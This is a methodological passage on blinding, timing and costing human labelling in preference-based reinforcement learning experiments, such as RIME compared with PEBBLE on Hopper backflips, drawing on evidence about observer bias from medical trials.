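In their human comparison of RIME and PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues had five students label Hopper backflips without knowing which method had produced each pair of GIFs. For each student, they started one RIME run and one PEBBLE run at the same time. When both runs had paused for labels, the researchers pooled the pairs from the two runs and shuffled them. After the student had labelled the whole pool, the software sent each label to the run that had produced the pair, and both agents resumed training.

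Each pooled session had 20 queries, ten from each run, so each student answered 200 over ten sessions. Every student had their own pair of runs, so a student with unusual taste or a habit of pressing the wrong key affected both methods.

The two clips in a pair always came from the same method, so none of the student's 200 answers compared RIME with PEBBLE. If RIME's agent was landing flips while PEBBLE's was still falling, the student never chose between a flip and a fall. RIME did clearly better in this experiment, but that result comes from scoring the trained agents with the hand-written backflip reward.

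*Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design for comparing image software by vote, in which participants see one image from each algorithm and click on the better one. This design suits tests of finished products, including finished agents. Comparing agents this way during training would let a biased labeller directly favour one method, and each reward model would learn partly from behaviour its own agent had never produced.

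Shuffling also reduces bias from labeller fatigue. If a student labelled all the RIME pairs first and all the PEBBLE pairs afterwards, they would be more tired when labelling the PEBBLE pairs. In a shuffled pool, each method's pairs are equally likely to come early or late, so fatigue affects both about equally over ten sessions. However, the labeller must wait for the slower run, and good clips from one method may change how the labeller judges the other's.

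### The procedure with hidden identifiers

The pooling needs a key, which is a file that links each anonymous query to its run. A version for two methods, A and B, could work like this:

```
for each labeller:
    start one run of method A and one run of method B

    repeat until both label budgets are used up:
        wait until both runs have paused and saved M pairs each
        start with an empty pool

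        for each saved pair from either run:
            draw a random code that no other pair has used
            toss a virtual coin to decide which clip goes on the left
            write the code, run, pair number and left-hand clip in the key
            render both clips again with identical settings
            name the new files after the code only
            add the code to the pool

        shuffle the pool

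        for each code in the pool:
            show the two clips
            store the key pressed and the time under the code

        when the whole pool has answers:
            use the key to turn key presses into labels
            send each label to the run that asked for it
            resume both runs together
```

Neither the labeller nor anyone who talks to the labeller during a session must be able to open the key that matches codes to methods. The codes have to be random. If the software numbers the pairs before it shuffles them, codes 1 to 10 will all belong to one method, and an observant labeller will soon work that out.

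Both runs should resume together, even if one run's answers are complete first. Otherwise the labeller might see one program resume and connect it with the clips they have just judged. Resuming together also keeps the two agents at matching points in training, which makes their clips harder to tell apart.

Before the first real session, the experimenter should check both the routing and the left–right conversion. One way is to run the whole procedure with two scripted teachers, one that always prefers the left-hand clip as saved and one that always prefers the right. Each run should receive only its own teacher's answers. An undetected mistake in the key would train each agent partly on labels meant for the other, making two different methods look alike.

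### When the labellers are the authors

Shuffling matters most when labellers have a stake in the result, as Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) did when they acted as the labellers in their own experiment in *STAIR*. STAIR chooses queries for tasks with several stages, such as opening a window, where a robot arm first grasps the handle and then pulls it. It favours pairs of clips that show the same stage, since a person may not know how to compare a good grasp with a good pull.

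To test this, the researchers judged whether the two clips in each query chosen by STAIR or PEBBLE were at the same stage. They gave 50 answers per task, on clips of about two seconds, and shuffled the queries so that they wouldn't know which method had chosen them. They judged a larger share of STAIR's pairs to be at the same stage. They didn't use these answers for training, because a scripted teacher supplied the labels for STAIR's main experiments.

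The risk of bias is greater here than in the RIME experiment, because every "same stage" answer to a STAIR query counts in STAIR's favour. Shuffling the queries can't fully remove this risk. One of PEBBLE's queries showed a window that was already closed beside an arm still closing it, while one of STAIR's showed two ways of closing the window. Anybody who knew what STAIR was designed to do could guess which method produced each query, and an author who was unsure about a borderline pair might give the answer the hypothesis predicted. People who hadn't heard of the hypothesis would have been better judges.

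Reports of similar experiments don't always describe blinding. In the CLARIFY comparison, the researchers did the labelling themselves, and the main account gives the numbers of runs and labels but describes no step to hide the method. The labellers may still have been blinded. But a labeller who tried harder for one method would answer more of its queries, and more accurately, and CLARIFY came out ahead on both measures.

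### What shuffling does not hide

A shuffled pool hides the method's name, but other clues can reveal it:

| Clue | How it gives the method away | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File names and dates | The name contains the run, or one run's files are all a minute older | Random codes, and new files written in shuffled order |
| Rendering | One program uses another camera, frame rate or background | One renderer for both runs |
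| Batch size | One method asks 30 questions and the other ten, so three quarters of the pool share a look | Equal sessions, or extra pairs to fill the smaller batch |
| Query choice | One method picks near-identical pairs and the other picks at random | The same selection rule, if the study isn't about selection |
| Visible skill | One agent is flipping and the other is still falling | None without hiding the behaviour itself |
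| Typical movements | One agent always lands on its knees | None without hiding the behaviour itself |

Cheng and colleagues avoided two of these problems by giving both methods ten queries per session and using the disagreement rule for both. If the batches have to differ in size, the software can add repeats of the smaller run's earlier queries. The labeller then sees equal numbers from both methods, and the repeats also measure how consistent the labeller is. However, the repeats take extra time, and the labeller's answers to them should stay out of the training data so that neither run gets more labels than planned.

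Visible skill is the hardest clue to deal with, because labellers can recognise a successful method by how well its agent performs. The difference may show early, since RIME reduces the drop in performance that PEBBLE can have after its exploration phase. RIME's clips might therefore look more practised from the second session onwards.

A labeller can tell two groups of clips apart without knowing which method produced each group. A student unfamiliar with the methods may notice that some Hoppers are better than others, but has no reason to favour either method. An author is likely to assume that the better ones came from the new method, and may also recognise the behaviour it tends to produce after months of watching earlier runs. This is a strong reason to use outside labellers in a comparison, even if an author would label more accurately.

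What the experimenter says can also bias labellers. Bylinskii and colleagues advise against names such as "our method", and warn that participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call the good-subject effect. A question like "how much do you like this tool I built yesterday?" encourages such answers, as does a working relationship between labeller and researcher, such as sharing a laboratory. The instructions for a pooled session don't need to mention that there are two methods.

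### Asking labellers to guess

An experimenter can test whether the blinding worked by asking the labeller to identify which method produced each pair of clips. After the last session, the labeller learns that there were two methods and sees 40 stored pairs from early, middle and late sessions. The software chooses the method for each pair at random, with equal probability. The labeller must answer "newer" or "older" even when unsure, because a weak hunch may still have affected the labels.

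If the clips reveal nothing, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever strategy the labeller uses. The number of correct guesses then follows the binomial distribution, like heads in 40 tosses of a coin. If the labeller really recognises a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected proportion correct is

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this equal to the observed proportion gives an estimate of s:

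| Correct guesses out of 40 | Chance of doing at least this well by luck | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 0% |
| 24 | 13% | 20% |
| 26 | 4% | 30% |
| 29 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 32 | 0.01% | 60% |

A labeller who gets 29 right can almost certainly tell the methods apart. So can one who gets only 11 right, because a score that low is just as unlikely by luck. The second labeller has swapped the methods' names and may have favoured the wrong method throughout the experiment.

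A shorter test would often miss a labeller who can sometimes tell which method produced a clip. Suppose a labeller recognises the methods in 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and so gets 70% right on average. With ten pairs, someone guessing every time would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, but this labeller would do so only 38% of the time. With 40 pairs and a threshold of 26 correct answers, the test would catch this labeller about four times in five.

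The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, which may not be quite true. A labeller may apply a single theory to every pair, for example that the agent landing on its knees is the old method. If that theory happens to be right, one lucky choice produces many correct guesses. It helps to ask for a reason after each guess. A fault such as one file loading more slowly can be fixed before the next labeller starts, but a reason such as "this one can actually flip" refers to the behaviour being compared, which can't be hidden.

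The test of whether labellers can tell which method produced a clip should come after all the labelling, because asking them prompts them to look for clues. A pilot labeller, whose answers won't be used in the results, can take it earlier.

A labeller can correctly guess which method produced a clip without being biased. Two outsiders can check the labels by answering a sample of stored queries from both runs. Suppose they agree with each other on 80% of each method's pairs, so neither set is harder to judge. If the original labeller agrees with them on 80% of the new method's pairs but only 65% of the old one's, the labeller probably took less care over the old method. Skip rates and answer times alone aren't enough to show this, because one method may produce clips that are harder to compare.

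### Who else should not know

Experimenters, like labellers, can favour a method, because they decide what to do when a run crashes, stalls or produces a strange learning curve. Suppose two methods are equally good and each run succeeds 70% of the time. If the experimenter restarts every failed run of the favoured method once, but accepts the other method's failures, the favoured method will succeed in 1 − 0.3² = 91% of cases. The experimenter may honestly believe that a software problem caused each failure they reran.

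The safest approach is to write the rules for restarting runs before the first one begins and limit them to technical faults, such as a full disk or lost labels. Whoever applies the rules should see the run's identifying code and error log but not its method or score. In a paired design like RIME's, it makes sense to restart both of a labeller's runs together, though the new pair will need new labels.

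Anyone who answers labellers' questions should also see only the anonymous clips. For example, a labeller may ask whether a backflip still counts if the robot lands on its knees. A helper who knows that the new method's agent usually lands that way may give a more lenient answer.

The analyst also has to choose which training step to compare, how much to smooth the curves, and whether to exclude a careless labeller. Someone outside the analysis can rename the methods X and Y and keep the key until those choices are final. If one method is well known for its strong results, the analyst may recognise it from its curves, so it is better still to write the analysis code using made-up data.

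In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) needed to rate the design of published trials without being influenced by the results. They edited the PDFs to blank out every table, graph and passage that compared blinded with unblinded assessments. For 16 of the trials, two authors at a different location from the rest of the team then did the rating. An experimenter could similarly decide whether to exclude a labeller based on the person's answers to the check queries, before seeing how the agents performed.

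Researchers should report exactly who was blinded. In medicine, the term "double blind" has been ambiguous enough to cause problems for research on blinding itself. A description such as "the labellers and the analyst did not know the method, but the person who restarted runs did" is much more informative than that term.

### What medical trials show about blinding

No experiment described here compares blinded and unblinded labelling of the same agents. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have long worried about observer bias. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* describes this as assessors' conscious or unconscious bias influencing the results, often in favour of the new treatment.

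Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers calculated the odds ratio, the odds of treatment failure with the new treatment divided by the odds with the comparison treatment. A value below 1 favours the new treatment.

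On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, unblinded assessors would typically find one of about 0.51. But the results varied widely between trials, and in six of the 21 the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

The unblinded assessors were too generous to both groups, but more so to patients on the new treatment:

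| | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Comparison treatment | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and they disagreed more often about those on the new treatment. A labeller can therefore agree well with outsiders overall and still be biased, so it is worth calculating their agreement separately for each method.

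Assessors who rate patients on a scale seem to have the same problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* cites a study in which unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations.

However, a larger study found no average effect. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of similar trials. They compared trials whose assessors were blinded with trials of the same kind of treatment whose assessors weren't. In 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.18. Outcomes that needed more judgement didn't clearly show more bias.

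The two studies disagree partly because of their designs. In the 2012 study, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, so little besides blinding could explain the difference between their ratings. But trials that use both kinds of assessor are rare and may not be typical. The 2020 study covers more ordinary trials, but its blinded and unblinded trials may have differed in other ways. For example, an unblinded trial might have had looser control over treatment, which could make the treatment look less effective and cancel out the assessors' optimism. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by the 2020 result and still recommend blinding where feasible.

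Later reviews suggest that the effect is real. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) combined evidence from 41 studies of bias in trials. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate subjective outcomes (ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.51 to 0.93). *The impact of blinding on trial results* is more cautious, rating evidence from assessors within the same trial as moderate and evidence from different trials as low.

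How far this applies to labelling depends on what the labels are for. The STAIR experiment is a fairly close match because its labellers judged outcomes, and their judgements were the result. In the RIME experiment, students' labels trained the agents, and a formula graded the agents. Students who knew which method they were labelling for would have been more like doctors who know which patients are on the new drug and look after them a little better.

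The medical evidence about that second problem is much weaker. Moustgaard and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.97 when healthcare providers knew the treatment but the patients or observers reporting the outcome did not. The plausible range was 0.64 to 1.45, so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. Wang and colleagues also judged the effects of blinding healthcare providers and data analysts to be uncertain.

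None of the medical figures can be used to correct an unblinded labelling experiment. A factor of 0.64 in an odds ratio can't be translated into a Hopper's score, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction even for medical trials. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias once it is in the data. The main reason to blind labellers is that pooling and shuffling clips takes little extra work if a program already saves them and waits for answers.

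### When the method cannot be hidden

Some comparisons between labelling methods can't be blinded because the labeller experiences the difference. A person knows whether they are comparing two clips or rating one, whether the screen has a skip button, and whether the software explains what the robot is unsure about. They can also tell pause-and-wait labelling from asynchronous labelling because they notice when the queries stop.

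In these cases the experimenter can still hide which version is new and what result they hope to find. Neutral names such as "version 1" and "version 2" help, as long as different participants see the versions in different orders. If each participant uses only one version, they don't need to know that another exists. This keeps participants from comparing the versions, but it takes more people because differences between labellers no longer cancel out.

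The choice of outcome matters even more. If a study compares two labelling screens by asking people which was easier to use, participants who know which one the researcher built may well favour it out of politeness. The medical evidence is again mixed. Wang and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.36 for outcomes that unblinded patients reported themselves, with moderate certainty, while Moustgaard and colleagues found 0.91 and couldn't rule out no effect.

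A safer comparison therefore relies on outcomes that participants can't easily adjust to please someone, such as the share of obvious queries they answer correctly or the performance of the agent they trained. If people have to judge the finished agents, a separate group who never saw either screen can do it. Opinions about the screens are still worth collecting, especially the reasons behind them, but they shouldn't decide which screen is better.

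## Measuring labeller time and waiting

The students who labelled backflips for RIME and PEBBLE spent about 5 minutes answering queries, but Cheng and colleagues report that each had to be available for about 20 minutes. They spent the rest of the time waiting for the agents to train and for the software to make new GIFs. Someone deciding whether to take part in a study like this would want to know the total time, but many papers give only the number of queries.

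Active labelling time is the time a labeller spends watching clips and answering. Waiting time is the time a labeller has to stay available with nothing to label. Attendance time is the sum of the two. A labeller who can go home and come back the next day isn't waiting, even if the agent trains all night.

### What to log

The software can calculate all three from four kinds of timestamp: when a session's clips are ready, when each query appears on the screen, when the labeller answers it, and when the session closes. It should also record arrivals, departures and breaks. Suppose a labeller finishes one session and stays for the next:

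| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Previous session closes | 14:00:00 |
| Ten new pairs of clips are ready | 14:06:00 |
| First pair appears on the screen | 14:06:20 |
| Labeller presses the break button | 14:06:40 |
| Labeller returns | 14:08:40 |
| Labeller answers the tenth pair and the session closes | 14:09:00 |

This labeller waited for 360 seconds and labelled for 40, so attendance was 400 seconds, 90% of it waiting. These figures exclude the two-minute break and the 20 seconds the labeller took to come back to the screen. If the software had logged only when the clips were ready and when the session closed, the measured labelling time would have been 18 seconds per query instead of 4.

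Those 20 seconds would count as waiting if the labeller had been watching a loading bar. Some studies leave loading time out of labelling time, which makes sense for comparing two screens, but the labeller still has to wait.

People forget to press break buttons, so the experimenter also needs a rule for unexplained gaps, preferably chosen before seeing any data. One option is to count any gap of more than a minute without a key press, mouse movement or replay as a break. A single long gap can distort the average. If a labeller answers 99 queries in 4 seconds each and leaves for ten minutes during the hundredth, the average is 10 seconds per query. The median is still 4 seconds, so both are worth reporting.

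### Times in published experiments

Christiano and colleagues report that contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, and that the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. The paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 15 minutes. At 3 to 5 seconds each, the 700 queries for a robot task would take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 queries for an Atari game would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The 5-hour figure therefore fits only if people took close to 3 seconds per query.

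These totals match the answering time alone, so they probably leave out the waits when the server ran out of clips.

The RIME figures include waiting, but the paper doesn't make clear whether each figure covers one run or both. Each student answered 100 queries for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE. If the 5 minutes of labelling cover both runs, the students took 1.5 seconds per query, half the fastest average in 2017. If they cover only one run, the students took a more ordinary 3 seconds. Waiting took up 75% of the 20-minute total if both figures cover the same work, but only 50% if the 5 minutes are for one run and the 20 minutes for both.

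Hejna and Sadigh give only the total time until the last answer, and say that they can't fully separate answering from training. In their main human experiment, one person trained four policies in parallel on a single computer, so the total covers four times the number of queries listed for each policy:

| Task | Queries per policy | Queries for all four | Total time | Total time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
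| Point Mass | 36 | 144 | 22 minutes | 9.2 seconds |
| Reacher | 48 | 192 | 28 minutes | 8.8 seconds |
| Window Close | 64 | 256 | 45 minutes | 10.5 seconds |
| Door Close | 100 | 400 | 1 hour | 9.0 seconds |

The last column is an upper limit on how long the person took to answer. If the true answering time was 4 seconds per query, between 54% and 62% of the total was waiting. Logging when each query appeared and when the person answered it would have given the actual answering time.

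### How much of a session is waiting

Under pause-and-wait labelling, the labeller never works at the same time as the agent. The share of attendance spent waiting is then

waiting share = training time / (training time + queries × seconds per query)

Training time here means all the time between sessions, including refitting the reward model and rendering new clips. On the first reading of the RIME figures, training takes 15 minutes and answering 200 queries at 1.5 seconds each takes 5, so the students spent 15/20 = 75% of their attendance waiting. Even if they had answered twice as fast, perhaps with more mistakes, their attendance would have fallen only from 20 minutes to 17.5.

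Pooling queries from two methods to hide which is which makes the labeller wait for the slower run. Suppose method A trains for 3 minutes between sessions and method B for 5, and each produces ten queries that take 4 seconds apiece to label. Each round then takes 5 minutes of waiting and 80 seconds of labelling, a total of 6 minutes 20 seconds. That is still quicker than running the methods one after the other, which would take 9 minutes 20 seconds for the same labels.

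Even two methods that are equally fast on average cause extra waiting if their speed varies, because the labeller has to wait for the slower run. If each takes either 3 or 5 minutes with equal probability, the average for one run is 4 minutes. But the labeller has to wait 5 minutes in three cases out of four, so the average wait for the pool is 4.5 minutes.

Pooling also hides how long a labeller would need to be present for each method alone. The software should therefore record both when each run's clips are ready and when the whole pool is ready. In the example above, those times would show that a labeller working only on method A would have waited 3 minutes per round.

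### Ways to cut the waiting

The most effective remedy is to stagger several runs, so that the labeller works on one while the others train. On the first reading of the RIME figures, each of the ten rounds had about 30 seconds of labelling and 90 seconds of waiting. With a second pair of runs, offset by a minute, the labeller would be busy for one minute in every two. Four pairs would remove the waiting completely. In general, the number of pairs needed is

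1 + (training time between sessions / labelling time per session)

which here is 1 + 90/30 = 4. This assumes that the computer can train eight agents without slowing down. It is also important to keep one run of each method in every pair, because a labeller who sees one method at a time may start to recognise it.

Fewer, larger sessions reduce waiting only if the agents also train for less time. If the students had answered 40 queries in each of five sessions, with the same 90-second gaps, they would have waited for 7.5 minutes instead of 15. But the agents would have trained for only half as long by the last session, so the students would have seen less of the agents' later behaviour. If the five sessions were spread over the original 15 minutes of training, the students would again wait for 15 minutes. The advantage of large, widely spaced sessions is that the gaps may be long enough for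 the labeller to leave and do something else.

Asynchronous labelling saves little time in short experiments. A run with 15 minutes of training and 5 minutes of labelling can't finish in less than 15 minutes, so the labeller saves at most 5 minutes and still spends two thirds of the session waiting. The saving is larger when labelling takes about as long as training.

### Why label counts mislead

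Some labels take more effort than others, although papers often compare methods by how many labels they need. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as two earlier studies by Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time. Their labellers compared clips a second or two long, while the earlier studies had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task.

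One recent study puts time on the graph directly. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, taught a simulated car to stay on a racetrack. A person first drove the car for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, a network that predicts what the game would show next. The person then gave feedback on what the simulator had recorded. In the version called DROPJ, the labeller first says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between the two only if both are. The other versions asked for an ordinary comparison, with or without ties, or for a label on each single frame:

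| Feedback | Average seconds per answer | Answers used for the best model | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on one frame | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| Comparison | 7.09 | 500 | 59 minutes |
| Comparison with ties | 7.36 | 500 | 62 minutes |
| Comparison with safety questions (DROPJ) | 7.88 | 500 | 66 minutes |

Because labelling a frame took less than a quarter as long as comparing clips, Kazantzidis and colleagues plotted driving performance against feedback time instead of the number of answers. They calculated feedback time by multiplying the number of answers by the average time for that kind of answer. After 20 minutes, enough for about 720 frame labels or 170 comparisons, every version that used comparisons drove considerably better than the one that used frame labels. This is stronger evidence for comparisons than a graph of label counts would be.

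The times come mainly from one labeller, though another person's averages for the three kinds of comparison were within one second of the first labeller's. Averaging also hides any speed-up with practice. Skipped queries take time too, and when both people went through the same 600 pairs, they both skipped 172 of them.

The study also shows that a count of answers can leave out a lot of waiting. An older method called ReQueST generated new clips by optimisation between rounds of feedback, taking over three minutes per clip. Its best model needed 102 minutes of answering and 242 minutes of waiting, so waiting took up 70% of the labeller's time. Letting a person drive in the simulator replaced those 242 minutes with 5.

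However, the researchers had to play the game 600 times to make the recordings that trained the simulator. If each drive took about 30 seconds, as the drives in the simulator did, that adds 5 hours of human time. Kazantzidis and colleagues assume that such recordings already exist, which may be true for a car company but not for a small laboratory starting a new task.

### When one judgement produces several labels

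Comparing groups of clips makes label counts even harder to interpret. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges up to about 200 clips by similarity. The user picks two groups and says which is better. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the software turns that one judgement into eight pairs, using every clip at least once, and stores each pair as a preference.

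Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning tried this screen and an ordinary pairwise one, both with the Hopper. With each screen, they gave feedback in seven rounds of 3 minutes, and the software retrained for about 2 minutes after each round. A session therefore took about 35 minutes, of which labellers spent 21 giving feedback and about 14 (40%) waiting.

The group screen produced 86.7% more preferences in the same feedback time, but one group judgement can produce several preferences. If each gave four on average, 187 preferences would need only 47 judgements, compared with 100 for 100 pairwise preferences. Nobody directly compared most of the stored pairs. They were still fairly accurate, since 10.8% disagreed with the true reward, against 12.8% for the pairwise screen.

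In a simulation in the same paper, which method scored higher on average depended on whether labelling was measured in judgements or preferences. When software chose the groups and a simulated person made 400 judgements, group comparisons gave an average of 1,209 preferences and pairwise comparisons gave 400. The agents trained on group comparisons scored higher on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave both methods the same number of preferences, the agents trained on group comparisons scored significantly lower.

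Neither count measures effort, because judging two groups of videos takes longer than judging two videos. The experiment with people avoids this problem by fixing the labelling time. The Hopper's average score was 1,043 with the group screen and 648 with the pairwise one, and the group screen produced the better agent in seven of the ten sessions. With only ten people, the difference was not statistically significant.

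Time doesn't measure effort either. Participants rated the group screen as harder to use, and the person who used it to train the best agent overall called it "more cognitively demanding". Someone might manage 21 minutes of that but not three hours. A one-minute questionnaire about effort can reveal this.

### Slower answers can be better

A screen that helps people notice more may also slow them down. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FARPLS*, using videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. Their labelling system, also called FARPLS, marks key moments in each video, such as collisions, and shows charts of unusual features. It also chooses the order of the video pairs and suggests a rest when someone's answers become inconsistent. Half of the 42 participants used it, and half used a plain screen with two videos. Everyone labelled 115 pairs, including ten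 repeats.

| | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Average labelling time, without loading | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Time per pair | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% |

People using FARPLS took 39% longer than people using the plain screen and were significantly more consistent. Whether the extra time was worth it depends on how much more information each answer carried. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong at random, the 79% agreement between repeats on the plain screen implies an error rate of about 12%, and the 89% agreement with FARPLS implies about 6%. By the same calculation that gave 0.029 bits for an answer with a 40% error rate, an answer from the plain screen carries about 0.47 bits and one from FARPLS about 0.68. That is about 44% more information per answer, so the information collected per minute was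 almost the same.

This is a rough estimate, and consistency isn't quite the same as accuracy. The study also didn't measure trained agents, so it can't show which set of answers would have produced the better robot. But if the estimate is about right, the slower screen makes more sense when the number of queries is limited, for example to 100 in an online run, than when the labeller's time is limited, for example to an hour.

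Lyu and colleagues also found that people got faster with practice, especially with FARPLS, so a short pilot will overestimate the time per query in a long experiment. If the same people use two screens in turn, half of them should start with each screen. Otherwise, practice on the first screen will make people faster on the second.

The study took each person 90 to 120 minutes, including instructions, loading and an interview. Labelling averaged 22 minutes with the plain screen and 31 with FARPLS, roughly a fifth to a third of the total time.

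### Response time as a clue to preference strength

Logging when each query appears and when the labeller answers also records response time, which most reward models ignore. People tend to answer quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Li, Zhang and colleagues used this pattern in their 2024 paper *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*.

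They relied on a model from psychology called drift diffusion. A person's leaning moves steadily towards the better option at a speed v, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the leaning reaches a threshold a in either direction. With a standard amount of noise, this gives

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

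where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2av between the two options. The second adds information about the size of the gap. With a threshold of 1:

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Telling a preference strength of 2 from a strength of 3 by choices alone would take hundreds of answers, because people almost always pick the better option in both cases. But the decision time differs by nearly a third. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that response times helped most when preferences were strong. They tested the method in simulations based on three datasets of real choices.

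Decision time is harder to measure with robot clips, because a labeller has to watch for a second or so before there is anything to decide. The recorded time therefore includes viewing as well as deciding, along with replays, distractions and the effects of practice. In the racetrack study, the standard deviation of the time for an ordinary comparison was 6.5 seconds, nearly as large as the average of 7.1. A slow answer might mean that the choice was close or that the labeller was distracted.

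Later work tries to make the idea more robust. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni and colleagues, 2025) extends it to more flexible reward models. *ResponseRank*, also from 2025, compares response times only within groups of similar answers, so that a slow labeller doesn't seem undecided about everything. For now, the safest use of response times in a robot experiment is as a check. If a labeller takes just as long over obvious pairs as over close ones, the times are little evidence of preference strength and should be left out of the reward model.

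### What labelling costs

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost $36 for five hours of labelling and $25 for a day of computing. From this they concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Halving the labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total, or 30%.

The estimate pays people only for the seconds they spend labelling. The federal minimum wage is still $7.25 an hour, but many labellers earn more. With an assumed wage of $20 and pay for attendance, the cost of labour for one run looks very different:

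| Paid time | At $7.25 an hour | At $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, all labelling | $36 | $100 |
| 10 hours, half of it waiting | $73 | $200 |
| 20 hours, three quarters of it waiting | $145 | $400 |

In the most expensive case, labour makes up $400 of the $425 total, or 94%, even if computing still costs $25. Halving the attendance would save $200, or 47% of the total, so the argument about diminishing returns no longer holds.

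The 20-hour case is plausible, since a labeller who stayed for the whole day-long run would attend for 24 hours. Booking labellers for particular slots avoids most of the waiting. On the falling label schedule for a 50-million-frame game, half of the 5,000 labels arrive in the first 5.6 hours. One labeller could attend for those hours, then return for five half-hour visits to provide the rest from a queue of clips. This takes about 8 paid hours, or roughly $160 at $20 an hour. However, the clips at each visit may be out of date or all show much the same stage of training.

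Kompatscher and colleagues paid each participant for attendance, with a €30 voucher for about two hours that included half an hour of training and an interview. Participants spent only 42 minutes of that time giving feedback, so an hour of feedback cost about €43, nearly three times the hourly rate of €15.

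## Comparing methods fairly when people are in the loop

With online labelling, researchers can't compare methods by training them all on the same labels. They can do this with image classifiers, because a new classifier can be trained on the same labelled photographs as earlier ones, even years later. In online labelling, the questions for each method are about its own agent, so once two agents behave differently, the labeller answers different questions for each. Labels on one agent's falls are little help to a reward model whose agent has learned to hop.

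Every new baseline therefore needs new human work, which limits what researchers test. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with four other preference-based methods when a program supplied the labels, but only with PEBBLE when people did. Hejna and Sadigh also compared their method only with PEBBLE in the human experiments. Taranovic and colleagues used stored clips, so they could train seven preference-learning methods on the same 1,000 human answers. They would have needed 7,000 answers if each method had required its own set of questions.

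Scores from an earlier paper can't replace collecting new labels, because they come from different labellers with different instructions. With five labellers and 100 queries per run, a new baseline needs 500 labels, and rerunning the old method alongside it brings the total to 1,000.

Methods that start from the same untrained policy can share their first batch of labels. On the 2017 robot tasks, a quarter of the 700 labels came from an untrained policy, so with sharing, each additional method would need 525 new labels. Sharing doesn't work if the methods explore differently before the first session.

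If one method produces clearer questions and gets better answers, that should count in its favour, so the experimenter should not correct for differences in the questions. The experimenter has to control everything else, starting with who labels for which method.

### Four ways to assign labellers

| Design | What it controls | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: one labeller serves both methods in the same sessions | The labeller's taste, error rate and tiredness | One method's clips may change how the labeller judges the other's |
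| In turn: one labeller serves one method and then the other, and half the labellers start with each | The labeller's taste and error rate, and the average effect of practice | Lessons from the first method may carry over to the second |
| Separate: chance decides which method each labeller serves | Any influence of one method's clips on the other's labels | Differences between people, so the study needs more of them |
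| Stored: every method learns from the same finished set of labels | All differences in the labels | The choice of clips may favour one method, and nobody labels the new agents' behaviour |

Cheng and colleagues used the pooled design, which suits two methods that ask the same kind of question.

Taking turns is simpler to run, but balancing the order only removes order effects that are the same whichever method comes first. Suppose that with inexperienced labellers, method A's agents score 100 and method B's score 80. People who label A's skilled agent first learn what good movement looks like, which adds 10 points to B's score afterwards, while people who label B first learn nothing that changes A's score. B then averages 85 across the two orders, so the measured gap is 15 points instead of 20, and recruiting more people doesn't correct it. As a check, the experimenter can compare A and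 B using only the results from the method each person labelled first, although this uses half the data.

Separate groups avoid that problem and are often the only option when labellers can see the difference between the methods. The FARPLS study split its 42 participants between two screens. The drawback is that one group may happen to contain more careful people.

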